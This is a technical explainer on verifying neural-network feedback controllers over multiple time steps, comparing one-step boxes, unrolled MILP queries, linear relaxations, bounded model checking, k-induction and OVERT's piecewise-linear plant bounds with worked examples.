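# Bounding many steps of a neural-network control loop at once

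## Bounding a closed loop over several steps

Closed-loop verification is a branch of formal verification that aims to prove how a physical system, which control engineers call the plant, will behave while a neural network steers it. The plant may be a car, a drone or a pendulum on a motor. At regular intervals the network receives the plant's current state, such as its position, speed and angle, and outputs a command. The plant responds, and the network receives the new state at the next interval. Plant and network together form the closed loop. Simulation can test the loop from thousands of initial states, but infinitely many others lie between them, and a rare failure may start from one of those. A proof has to cover them all, so it starts from a set of possible initial states and bounds the set of states the loop could be in after one step, two steps, and so on up to some last step.

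The simplest way to bound a closed loop over several steps is to take one step at a time. A box is computed that contains every state possible after the first step, then a box for the second step is computed from the first, and so on. Each box is somewhat too large, and the excess carries over into the next, so after a modest number of steps the boxes may be too large to prove anything. The alternative is to chain several steps into one long computation and bound the final states directly from the initial set. This usually gives tighter bounds but requires more computation as the chain gets longer.

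### The loop and its reachable sets

Write x(t) for the state at step t, a list of numbers. The controller c computes a command from the state, and the plant's update function f computes the next state from both:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), c(x(t)))

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) updates the state x to x + (F(x) + B c(x) + ε) δ. F describes how the plant moves on its own, the matrix B describes how strongly each command in c(x) acts on each part of the state, and δ is the length of a time step. The disturbance ε may take any value in a fixed set, so one state has many possible successors, and a proof has to hold for all of them.

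The controllers in most of this work are ReLU networks, which alternate two operations. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants, then a layer of ReLUs (rectified linear units) applies max(x, 0) to each resulting number. Linear layers are easy to analyse, so the network's difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete even without a plant attached, as Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) note in *OVERT*, the paper behind the verification algorithm of the same name. The plant may also contain nonlinear functions, such as the sine of a pendulum's angle.

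A loop small enough for pencil and paper already shows most of what can go wrong. An object moves along a line, with position p and velocity v. Its controller is a single ReLU: it pushes the object back with acceleration max(p, 0) when p is positive, and otherwise does nothing. With a time step of length 1 the update is

p' = p + v

v' = v − max(p, 0)

and the object starts at rest, v0 = 0, somewhere between p0 = −1 and p0 = 1.

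The reachable set R(t) contains every state that the loop can be in at step t. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define it recursively: R(0) is the initial set, and R(t+1) contains the successors of all states in R(t). The object on the line starts at rest. If it starts at or to the left of zero, it receives no push and stays where it is. If it starts at some p0 > 0, it is still at p0 after step 1, but its velocity is now −p0. At step 2 it is at 0, and a second push has brought its velocity to −2p0, so at step 3 it is at −2p0. Over all starting positions, p3 covers exactly the interval [−2, 0].

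Computing R(t) exactly is infeasible for a real controller and a nonlinear plant, so verifiers compute a sound bound, a set that must contain all of R(t) and may contain more. This set is usually a box, with one interval for each state variable.

We can use these sets to answer questions about a finite number of steps. A safety property requires that no reachable set up to the last step T touches an unsafe set. A goal-reaching property requires the loop to arrive in a goal set. In two of the OVERT benchmarks, a pendulum's angle has to stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps, and a car has to enter a small box near the origin within 10 steps. Everett and colleagues define goal-reaching as the whole final set lying inside the goal, whereas Akinwande and colleagues require only that each trajectory be in the goal at some step, which can differ between trajectories. This weaker property is proved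 if any single R(t) lies entirely inside the goal, but it can also hold when none does.

A sound bound can prove a property but cannot refute one. If the bound does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the reachable set, which lies inside the bound. If the bound does overlap the unsafe set, the question remains open, because the loop may never visit any of the states in the overlap. Suppose a position below −2.5 at step 3 is unsafe. The bound [−2, 0] proves that the object on the line never gets there. The bound [−4, 1] is also sound, but it includes unsafe positions, so it cannot prove this.

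Any such proof applies only to the discrete-time model. The update above is an Euler step, which moves the object at its old velocity for a full time unit and ignores any change in velocity during that unit. A digital controller typically holds its command constant between samples, and a constant acceleration a moves the object an extra a/2 in one time unit. Starting from p0 = 1, the physical object would be at 0.5, −0.75 and −2.25 after one, two and three units, compared with 1, 0 and −2 in the model. The lower bound of −2 on p3, although proved for the model, therefore does not hold for the physical object.

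A time step this long is crude. *D-SafeMPC* (2026), a paper on safe robot control, puts the error of one Euler step on the order of the squared sampling interval, so shorter steps help. But covering the same stretch of time then takes more steps, and ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that verification error accumulates at every step. As a result, analyses have proven smaller safe regions for controllers that run at a higher frequency, even though these controllers usually perform better. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) instead bounds the mismatch separately. It derives one bound for the difference between Euler steps and continuous motion and another for the error of its learned plant models, and includes both in the inequalities to be checked. Without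 some such addition, the result applies only to the model. Sidrane and colleagues consider the discrete-time and continuous-time problems so different that they decline to compare OVERT with tools for continuous time.

### Three descriptions of a ReLU

To bound a loop, an algorithm needs the relation y = max(x, 0) in a form it can process. All the standard forms start from an interval [l, u] that must contain the input x. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0, it always equals x. In both cases the neuron is linear over the interval and is called stable. Only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need special treatment. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) give three descriptions of them in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*.

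The exact description adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

With a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x forces y = x. With a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, and y must be 0. So a acts as a switch between the two branches of the ReLU. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, proved this form equivalent to the ReLU and built a verifier on it. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A MILP solver finds the exact minimum or maximum of a state variable by searching over the settings of the switches. In the worst case, the search grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Tjeng and colleagues still verified image classifiers with more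 than 100,000 ReLUs, in part because a large share of those were stable over the inputs they considered.

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, one can eliminate it from the constraints. The inequality y ≤ u·a requires a to be at least y/u, the one with l requires a to be at most (x − l − y)/(−l), and a suitable a exists exactly when the lower limit does not exceed the upper. That leaves

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

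In the (x, y) plane, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used them to rule out large parts of the search over ReLU branches at once. A linear program with a triangle for every unstable neuron has no switches to search over, so it is far easier to solve than the MILP. Its optimum is a sound bound because every true pair (x, y) lies inside the triangle.

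The loosest of the three descriptions keeps the upper edge of the triangle and replaces the two lower edges by one line:

αx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for some fixed α between 0 and 1

This form suits linear bound propagation, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues developed under the name CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Backward propagation starts from the quantity of interest and works back through the network, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient, until only the initial state is left. A short formula then gives the extremes of the resulting linear expression over a box of initial states. The method needs no optimization solver, and Zhang and colleagues used it to bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. *Bridging Control with Neural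 Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the successor tool, puts the running time close to that of an ordinary gradient computation. The tool has similar pairs of lines for sines, products and other functions, so it can bound the plant and controller in the same computation.

The triangle and the pair of lines are both relaxations that replace the exact relation with looser constraints that still contain it and are easier to solve. How loose they are depends on the interval. For l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle permits any output from 0 to 1/2 at x = 0, where the ReLU gives 0. A narrower interval makes a smaller triangle, and if the interval does not contain zero in its interior, the neuron is stable and the relaxation is exact.

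### Three steps of the small loop

At step 1, the object on the line has position p1 in [−1, 1] and velocity v1 in [−1, 0], and both intervals are exact. As a first try, a one-step method can keep only the box these intervals form and compute step 2 as if any position in it could occur with any velocity. This gives p2 between −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 + 0 = 1, and v2 in [−2, 0]. One more step gives p3 between −2 − 2 = −4 and 1 + 0 = 1, while the true range of p3 is [−2, 0].

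This calculation uses no relaxation, and the intervals at every step are the exact extremes over the previous step's box. All the excess comes from the boxes themselves, which contain combinations that the loop cannot produce. For example, the box after the first step contains the corner p1 = 1, v1 = 0, but an object at 1 after that step started at 1, and the controller has already pushed it to a velocity of −1. Replacing what is known about a state with a simple explicit set is called concretization, and the resulting loss of precision is concretization error. Sidrane and colleagues call one-step sets "concrete" for this reason, and Chen and colleagues speak of a "recursive" analysis. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, use an older name, the wrapping effect, for the build-up of this error over many steps.

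An unrolled query avoids the intermediate boxes. It lays copies of plant and controller end to end, one copy per time step, and bounds a later state as a function of the initial one. Writing a0 for max(p0, 0) and a1 for max(p1, 0), and substituting the updates into each other, one gets

p3 = p0 − 2·a0 − a1, with p1 = p0

Both ReLUs now depend on the same number p0, and even the triangle relaxation gives the exact range. Over [−1, 1] it requires each of a0 and a1 to be at least 0, at least p0, and at most (p0 + 1)/2. Substituting the upper limit for both gives p3 ≥ p0 − 3(p0 + 1)/2 = −p0/2 − 3/2, which is smallest at p0 = 1, where it equals −2. Substituting the lower limits gives p3 ≤ p0 when p0 is negative and p3 ≤ −2p0 when it is positive, so p3 is at most 0. The linear program returns [−2, 0].

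Sidrane and colleagues call a mixture of the two methods "hybrid-symbolic", after their word "symbolic" for unrolled queries. An unrolled query to step 2 finds p2 in [−1, 0] and v2 in [−2, 0], both exact. The method then concretizes this state and begins again from the resulting box, which this report calls a restart. One more step gives p3 in [−3, 0]. The box includes the corner p2 = −1, v2 = −2, which is unreachable because an object at −1 started there and never moved. This single restart makes the bound too loose to show that p3 never falls below −2.5.

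### Relaxation error and concretization error

The triangle's good result is partly luck. The triangle touches the ReLU at x = −1, 0 and 1, and the extremes of p3 happen to come from starts at 0 and 1. The relaxation is loose between these points and also at p0 = 0, where it permits a0 = a1 = 1/2 and so p3 = −1.5, although the object does not actually move.

Both ReLUs have negative coefficients in the formula for p3, so backward propagation uses their upper lines for the lower bound and their lower lines, y ≥ αx, for the upper bound. The lower bound is −2, as before. If both neurons have the same α, the upper bound is p3 ≤ p0 − 3α·p0. With α = 0 this becomes p3 ≤ p0, which gives a bound of 1. That is no better than the upper bound from the one-step boxes, even though the query covers all three steps without concretizing anything in between. The remaining looseness is relaxation error, the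 loss from describing a nonlinear function by looser constraints. The choice of slope matters, because with α = 1/3 the terms in p0 cancel and the upper bound is 0.

The velocity at step 3 shows the same thing for the triangle, and also shows where the interval [l, u] comes from. The third push depends on max(p2, 0), so drawing the triangle requires a range for p2. Such ranges often come from a quick run of one-step boxes, the preliminary sets, which here gave p2 in [−2, 1]. The true range is [−1, 0], over which the neuron is stable and the push is zero. Over [−2, 1] the neuron counts as unstable, and its triangle permits an output of up to (p2 + 2)/3. For the start p0 = 1, where p2 = 0, the triangle therefore allows a push of 2/3 that never occurs, and the bound on v3 becomes [−8/3, 0] instead of [−2, 0]. A MILP over the same three steps, with the same loose range for p2 but a switch in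 place of each triangle, returns [−2, 0].

| How the three steps are bounded | p3 | v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | [−2, 0] | [−2, 0] |
| A box after every step | [−4, 1] | [−3, 0] |
| Unrolled to step 2, restart, one more step | [−3, 0] | [−2, 0] |
| Unrolled over three steps, triangles | [−2, 0] | [−8/3, 0] |
| Unrolled over three steps, two lines with α = 0 | [−2, 1] | [−8/3, 0] |

Unrolling removes concretization error between steps but leaves relaxation error unchanged. Some concretization error still enters through the preliminary sets, where it widens the intervals and enlarges the triangles. This is why the restart row has a tighter bound on v3 than either fully unrolled relaxation. Its range for p2 came from an unrolled query and was tight enough to show that the third push is zero. Using that range in the triangle relaxation over all three steps would also bring v3 back to [−2,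 0].

A tighter convex relaxation of each individual neuron would not help either, because none exists. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the triangle is already the tightest. They also spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the relaxed problem to optimality for a range of image classifiers, and the results were only slightly better than those of looser methods. The smallest harmful perturbation that an attack could find was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest one that the optimal relaxation could rule out. Some of that gap may exist because the attack missed smaller harmful perturbations, and a classifier is not a control loop. Still, an unrolled control loop contains a copy of the controller for every step, and its relaxation can lose precision at every neuron in every copy.

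Splitting the problem into cases can remove relaxation error. When the starts in [−1, 0] and those in [0, 1] are treated separately, both ReLUs that affect p3 are stable in each case, so all three descriptions coincide and no relaxation is needed. An unrolled query then gives the exact ranges for p3, which are [−1, 0] for the left half and [−2, 0] for the right half. The one-step boxes also improve because they start from smaller sets, but only to [−1, 0] and [−3, 1]. The remaining excess in the right half is all concretization error, because its box after step 1 still contains an unreachable state, an object at position 1 with no velocity.

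## Copying the network once per step in bounded model checking

The three-step queries about the object on the line looked for the extremes of a later state. An unrolled graph can also settle a yes-or-no question: can any trajectory reach a bad state within k steps? Bounded model checking, a technique that engineers first used on hardware and software, turns this question into one logical formula. The formula combines three conditions. I(x) holds if x is an initial state, B(x) holds if x violates the property, and the transition relation T(x, x') holds if the system can move from x to x' in one step. For k steps, one chains k copies of T and adds the negated property:

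I(x(0)) ∧ T(x(0), x(1)) ∧ … ∧ T(x(k−1), x(k)) ∧ (B(x(0)) ∨ … ∨ B(x(k)))

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". If a neural network controls the system, every copy of T contains a copy of the network. A solver then searches for states x(0) to x(k) that satisfy the whole formula. If it finds some, the formula is satisfiable, and the states form a trajectory from an initial state to a bad one. If it shows that there are none, the formula is unsatisfiable and the system is safe for k steps, though it may still reach a bad state at step k + 1.

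Suppose k is 3 and positions below −1.5 are bad for the object on the line. The solver might return the start p0 = 0.8, from which the object's next three positions are 0.8, 0 and −1.6. If only positions below −2.5 are bad, the formula is unsatisfiable. A sound bound could prove that the object avoids the bad positions in the second case, but it could not prove that the object reaches one in the first.

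### The loop as a mixed-integer program

Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, applied this idea to closed loops with ReLU controllers and knew of no earlier tool that did so. Their program, NSVerify, writes each ReLU y = max(x, 0) as

y ≥ x, y ≤ x + Mδ, y ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}

where M is a constant larger than any magnitude x can reach. This is the exact description from the previous section with the switch reversed and M in place of the limits l and u. A single constant saves the work of computing preliminary sets, but it has a cost. MILP solvers discard parts of their search by relaxing the switches, which here gives a triangle over all of [−M, M] instead of over the neuron's actual range.

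For n steps, NSVerify makes n copies of the constraints for controller and plant and sets the output of each plant copy equal to the input of the next controller copy. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the resulting MILP has a solution exactly when some initial state leads to a target state in n steps. The theorem covers plants that are "linearly definable", meaning that linear constraints on real and integer variables can express the update. This allows case distinctions, as in their example of a cart on a track of length 10 that stops instantly at either end.

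A pendulum does not qualify, because its update contains a sine. For such plants, they train small ReLU networks to imitate the nonlinear functions and include them in the program as part of the plant. A large enough network can approximate a continuous function arbitrarily closely, but they suggest error measures such as the average over a sample, which does not bound the worst case. The MILP is therefore exact for the approximated plant, but its error for the real plant is unknown.

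In the multi-step experiments, the pendulum started up to π/64 radians right of vertical, moving right at up to 0.3 radians per second, and the query was whether its angle could still exceed a small threshold after n steps. Each step added about 246 binary variables. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 0.06 seconds for one step and between 77 and 150 seconds for eight. At 20 steps per simulated second, eight steps cover 0.4 seconds of motion.

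One two-step query returned a trajectory that starts at angle 0.049 with velocity 0.115. The controller applies torques of −1.54 and −0.93, both in the right direction, but two steps are not enough to bring the pendulum below the threshold of π/100, and it ends at 0.037. The solver's trajectory has velocities of −0.075 and −0.176 after the two steps, while the pendulum's own equations give −0.079 and −0.185 for the same start and torques. The true angle still ends near 0.036, so the counterexample is still valid. But the velocity error from the approximate dynamics roughly doubled in one step, and Akintunde and colleagues warn that longer horizons need finer approximations.

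Controllers with memory need a second unrolling, because a recurrent network feeds hidden values from one step into the next, so its command at step n depends on every observation up to then. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) replaces the recurrent network at step n with an equivalent feed-forward network that has a layer for each observation so far. The program contains one such network per step, each longer than the last. One version of the construction multiplies each observation by the input weights at the start and carries the 16 results through the layers until they are needed. The other carries the two raw numbers, angle and velocity. At eight steps, the first version had 11,130 variables and took 240 to 693 seconds, while the second had 4,970 and took about 0.7 seconds. One query showed that, with the pendulum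 starting upright and at rest, the controller pushed left three times in a row and let it fall.

### Environments without equations of motion

Controllers for computer networks operate in environments that are easier for this method to handle. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues built whiRL, which passes k copies of a controller to the neural-network verifier Marabou. They used whiRL to check three systems trained by reinforcement learning. Aurora sets the rate at which a sender transmits data over the Internet, Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next few seconds of a video stream, and DeepRM assigns jobs to machines in a cluster.

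Aurora's input is a history of three statistics about the connection over the last ten rate changes. whiRL does not model the Internet. Its transition relation mainly requires the history to shift by one place, and the newest entry may be anything the property permits. These constraints are linear, so no stand-in network is needed. The relation may allow transitions that no real connection would produce, so a counterexample can be spurious, but proofs remain valid. Marabou could not handle Aurora's smooth activation functions, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them with ReLUs and retrained the network. The verdicts apply to the retrained version.

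Some properties are liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually, such as Aurora raising its rate while the connection stays excellent. A finite trajectory can violate such a property if it returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, because the system could then repeat the loop forever. whiRL therefore adds the condition that the last state equals an earlier one. Pensieve never revisits a state because its input includes the number of video chunks left, so whiRL only searches for a long enough run without a good state.

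In the results below, k is the number of states in a run, so k = 1 covers a single decision. The last column gives results for the successor tool, whiRL 2.0.

| Property | Bounded check (whiRL) | Induction (whiRL 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora does not keep its rate unchanged forever on an excellent connection | no violation up to k = 10 | not reported |
| Aurora eventually speeds up on an excellent connection | violated at k = 2 | proved at k = 2, seconds |
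| Aurora slows down at once under heavy packet loss | violated at k = 1 | not reported |
| Aurora eventually slows down under heavy packet loss | no violation up to k = 8, timeout at k = 9 | proved at k = 5, about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve eventually leaves the lowest resolution on a fast connection | violated at every k from 2 to 8 | not reported |
| Pensieve does not stay at high resolution on a slow connection | no violation up to k = 8 | narrower version proved at k = 1, about 20 minutes |

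DeepRM failed three of its four properties within seconds at k = 1, where the check involves no unrolling. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls such checks step-wise, meaning that they test whether a policy picks an unsafe action in a given state but not what happens afterwards.

whiRL found every violation at the smallest k it tried, and the slow queries were those for properties without violations. For Aurora's slowdown under heavy loss, the queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to 6 and hours at 7 and 8, and at 9 they exceeded the 24-hour limit. This is typical of the method, because a solver can stop at the first bad trajectory it finds, but to prove that there is none it has to rule out every combination of ReLU branches. Aurora has only 48 ReLUs, so the query that timed out contained 432 across its nine copies of the network. Tjeng and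 colleagues could verify far larger classifiers because many of their neurons were stable, but Aurora's history ranges over a wide set of conditions, which probably leaves many more of its neurons unstable.

### Induction over k steps

A bounded check cannot show that a congestion controller will behave well for as long as it runs. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. For a liveness property, the new query drops the initial condition and the loop and looks for any k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good:

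T(x(1), x(2)) ∧ … ∧ T(x(k−1), x(k)) ∧ ¬G(x(1)) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(x(k))

where ¬G(x) means that x is not a good state. If no such run exists, the system can never go k states without a good one, and the property holds for runs of any length. For a safety property, the query looks for k consecutive states of which the last is bad. If there are none, a bad state can occur only among the first few states of a run, and an ordinary bounded check covers those. A satisfiable induction query may be a false alarm, because its run may start in a state that the system never reaches. whiRL 2.0 then increases k and alternates between the two kinds of query until one is conclusive or time runs out.

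This worked for Aurora's slowdown under heavy loss. Five copies of the network were enough to prove it for runs of any length, whereas whiRL had timed out on a bounded check with nine. Any nine consecutive states with no good state include five in a row with none, so if both papers analysed the same network, the nine-state query was unsatisfiable. The Pensieve proof is narrower than its name suggests. Amir and colleagues assume a fixed buffer level and download times between 4 and 15 seconds per chunk, and they prove that the network never ranks the highest resolution first.

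The two results on whether Aurora eventually speeds up contradict each other. Eliyahu and colleagues report a loop in which the network keeps lowering its rate on an excellent connection. That loop would satisfy the induction query for every k, yet Amir and colleagues report that the query is unsatisfiable at k = 2 and say they used the earlier formulation. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a competing tool, traces an error in whiRL's Aurora results to an incorrectly encoded property and reports that whiRL's developers confirmed a mistake. That may explain the conflict, though a difference between the trained networks could too. Neither result deserves much weight until someone reruns both queries on one network. The solver's answer also depends on how a person translated "eventually speeds up" into constraints on 30 inputs.

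Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that reachability is undecidable when the environment can respond in several ways and the number of steps is unlimited, so induction cannot always succeed. They therefore turned to bounded properties, which they recommend for finding shallow bugs.

### Longer checks since 2025

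By 2025 the same research line had made k-step checks much faster. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) checked whether a recurrent controller landing a simulated spacecraft kept the craft's tilt within a limit after a given number of steps. The 2019 method took 8,000 to 8,600 seconds for five steps and exceeded the 10,000-second time limit at six. A later encoding treats the network's memory as a variable passed from each step to the next, so the copy of the network no longer grows with each step. For ten steps, that encoding took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds and the 2025 method took 396 to 553 seconds.

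The last gain comes from preliminary sets. The method first runs quick one-step bounds through the loop and uses them to identify stable neurons, whose binary variables it can remove from the MILP. On their own, the quick bounds settled every query up to two steps but only one of the three at step three. They can loosen quickly. For a toy network in the paper, the bound on the output grows by 1 at every step, although the output is always 0. For ten steps, the speed-up over the plain MILP is about fourfold, less than the order of magnitude mentioned in the abstract.

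Hosseini and colleagues also prove properties without a time limit by searching for an inductive invariant, a set that contains all initial states and that no transition leaves. For one controller that balances a pole on a cart, the search proved within seconds that the pole stays up indefinitely. For another, with a single layer of 32 units, the search ran out of time on two of the four tilt limits. These proofs apply to piecewise-linear approximations of the cart and pole.

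*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) applies k-induction to plants whose equations are unknown. The method trains a neural network as a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose values separate the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. A solver checks each candidate over the whole state space, using predictions one step and k steps ahead from a model built on a single recorded trajectory. If the check fails, the method adds the counterexamples to the training data and continues the search.

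### Plants with smooth nonlinearities

The methods that unroll into a MILP all replace sines and cosines with piecewise-linear functions, and none of the proofs above includes a margin for the resulting error. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this substitution by not unrolling. Their example is a car that must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. The effect of gravity at position p depends on cos(3p). They divide the state space into small cells, bound the network's commands in each cell, and replace the cosine with its minimum and maximum there. These bounds hold for the true cosine, and they use them to prove that the car reaches the top from every starting state.

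But this method works one step at a time, keeping only the list of cells the car might occupy after each step. If a cell is too large, the car may appear able to stay in it forever. Ruling that out took 341,523 cells for a state with just two variables, and the number can grow explosively with more variables. To unroll such a plant soundly, a solver needs piecewise-linear bounds that are guaranteed to enclose the cosine and still depend on its input. OVERT constructs such bounds.

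## OVERT's piecewise-linear relations and restarts

Sidrane and colleagues released OVERT as a preprint in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2022. It verifies loops with ReLU controllers and smooth plants. It first encloses each nonlinear function in the plant's update between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. The whole loop then consists of linear and piecewise-linear constraints, which OVERT can copy once per time step and pass to a MILP solver. Unlike NSVerify's stand-in networks, which may lie above or below the true plant, OVERT's bounds always contain it. Any proof about the enclosed loop therefore also holds for the original discrete-time loop.

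### Relations instead of ranges

Suppose an object moves at a speed v between 0 and 1, and drag slows it according to v' = v − v². The cell method of Julian and Kochenderfer would replace v² with its smallest and largest values, here 0 and 1. Subtracting one number in [0, 1] from another can give anything in [−1, 1], so the method would bound v' by [−1, 1], while the true range is [0, 0.25]. The bound is loose because the range for v², though exact, allows v = 0 together with v² = 1.

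A relational abstraction rules out such pairs because it bounds the output by functions of the input. For v between 0 and 1,

v − 1/4 ≤ v² ≤ v

The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the curve, and the lower bound is the tangent at v = 1/2. Substituting them into v' = v − v² gives 0 ≤ v' ≤ 1/4. This range is exact because the terms in v cancel, even though each bound is off by as much as 0.25. For a larger update, the computed range is usually wider than the exact one.

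The relation between a nonlinear function's input and output matters even more over several steps. An unrolled query is precise because it expresses later states in terms of the initial state. Bounding each nonlinear term, such as v², only by a range would lose that dependence, even if the method never enclosed the state in a box between steps.

### Rewriting the update into functions of one variable

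Tight bounds are easy to construct for a curve and hard to construct for a function of several variables. OVERT therefore breaks the plant's update into small pieces. Sidrane and colleagues use the example sin(x² + y − log z), with each variable between 1 and 2. Rewriting introduces a new variable for every operation:

a = x²

b = a + y

c = log z

d = b − c

f = sin d

OVERT keeps the second and fourth lines unchanged because they are linear. Each of the other lines applies a function to one variable, and OVERT replaces the line with two inequalities, such as c ≤ (upper bound of log z) and c ≥ (lower bound of log z). Each bound only has to hold over the interval its input can reach, which follows from the intervals of earlier variables. For example, since a lies in [1, 4] and c in [0, 0.69], d lies in [1.31, 6], and OVERT bounds the sine over that interval.

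A product of two variables needs another trick, because it is neither linear nor a function of one variable. For positive x and y, OVERT uses

x·y = exp(log x + log y)

which contains only a sum and functions of one variable. If x or y can be zero or negative, OVERT first shifts and rescales both. It writes x = p·s + q and y = r·t + m, with constants chosen so that s and t run from a small positive number ξ to 1 + ξ. Multiplying out gives

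x·y = pr·s·t + pm·s + qr·t + qm

and the only nonlinear term left is the product s·t of two positive numbers. This costs precision, because a single product now needs bounds for two logarithms and an exponential, each with its own error. The logarithm also bends most sharply close to ξ, so its bounds need more segments there.

How often the trick is needed depends on the plant. Of the four plants Sidrane and colleagues tested, only the car has products of different variables, because its position changes by its speed times the cosine or sine of its heading. The pendulum's update contains one sine, as does the update for TORA, a cart on a spring that can be pushed by a rotating mass inside it. The adaptive cruise control model contains two squares, one for each car's friction.

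### Secants above, tangents below

The function x² on [0, 1] shows how the bounds work. It is convex (it bends upwards), so a secant, the straight line between two points on the curve, lies above the curve between them. A single secant from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the upper bound y = x, which exceeds x² by at most 0.25, at x = 0.5. Two secants with a break at 0.5 give the upper bound y = x/2 on the left half and y = 3x/2 − 1/2 on the right half. Their largest excess is 0.0625, at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75. In general, a secant across an interval of width w exceeds x² by at most w²/4, so halving the width divides the maximum error by four.

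OVERT places the breaks so that the area between the bound and the function is as small as possible. Setting the derivative of that area to zero gives a condition for each break x(i) between its neighbours x(i−1) and x(i+1):

f'(x(i)) = (f(x(i+1)) − f(x(i−1))) / (x(i+1) − x(i−1))

The slope of the curve at a break has to equal the slope of the line joining the two neighbouring breaks. For x² on [0, 1] with one break, this means 2x = 1, so the break belongs at 0.5. For x³ it means 3x² = 1, and the break moves right to about 0.577, towards the part where the cubic bends more. A numerical solver finds these points. If it places them slightly wrong, the bound is a little looser but still valid, because any secant of a convex function lies above the curve between its endpoints.

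OVERT uses tangents as lower bounds for a convex function, since they lie on or below the curve. Over a fixed interval, the tangent at the midpoint leaves the smallest area between the line and the curve. This is because the area under a straight line equals the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, and only the tangent that touches the curve there reaches the curve's full height. It therefore has the largest area under it.

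The first and last tangents are exceptions and touch the curve at the region's end points. This makes the bounds of neighbouring regions meet, which OVERT needs because many functions are convex in one region and concave in the next. For x² on [0, 1], the three tangents touch the curve at 0, 0.5 and 1, and their equations are y = 0, y = x − 1/4 and y = 2x − 1. Neighbouring tangents meet at 0.25 and 0.75, where they are 0.0625 below the curve. With two secants as the upper bound, neither bound is more than 0.0625 from the curve.

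For a concave function, the upper bound uses tangents and the lower bound uses secants. The sine is convex between −1 and 0 and concave between 0 and 1, so its upper bound uses secants on the left and tangents on the right. With only two tangents on the right, at 0 and at 1, the bound would exceed the sine by at most about 0.046, near x = 0.655. In the pendulum benchmarks, one step adds 0.2 times the sine to the velocity, so this excess could raise the upper bound on velocity by about 0.009 radians per second per step. Sidrane and colleagues' experiments used enough segments to keep the largest relative error of each bound below 2%.

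Their abstract's description of the bounds as "optimally tight" needs some qualification. The derivation shows that the derivative of the area is zero at the chosen breaks. Sidrane and colleagues observed in practice that these points are also minima, but they leave the general proof for tangents open. The optimization also treats each one-variable function separately, so the enclosure of the composed update may be much looser than the best possible one. None of this affects soundness. To guard against rounding errors, OVERT shifts every upper bound up and every lower bound down by a small constant.

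The last step is to write each bound as a single formula. OVERT builds it from hat functions, each of which is 1 at one break, falls to 0 at the neighbouring breaks, and stays 0 beyond them. The two-secant bound on x² becomes

g(x) = 0.25·max(0, min(2x, 2 − 2x)) + max(0, 2x − 1)

The minimum and maximum are piecewise linear, and since min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0), both reduce to ReLUs, so a solver can treat the enclosed plant as a few extra neurons. In a first version from 2019, Sidrane and colleagues proposed using the construction with any neural-network verifier. They built a prototype on the verifier Reluplex, but a MILP turned out to be faster. Finer bounds add binary variables to the MILP, but in their experiments the solving time depended much more on the controller's binary variables.

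The same construction can enclose a smooth activation function inside the controller. Sidrane and colleagues tried this on a pendulum controller with one layer of 25 tanh neurons and got boxes close to the simulated states. They do not expect the method to scale as well with smooth activations as it does with ReLU networks.

### The mixed-integer program over several steps

An unrolled query from step 0 to step n chains copies of the controller and the plant into one program, as in NSVerify, but with the enclosed plant instead of stand-in networks. OVERT solves this program twice for each state variable, once to minimize its value at step n and once to maximize it. The minimum and maximum values define a box that contains the reachable set. The pendulum has two state variables and needs four optimizations per query, while cruise control has six and needs twelve. The number of optimizations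 grows linearly with the number of state variables, although each one may become harder to solve.

The switches describe the ReLUs exactly, so the controller adds no relaxation error. The error inside a query comes only from the plant's bounds, and the box at the end adds concretization error.

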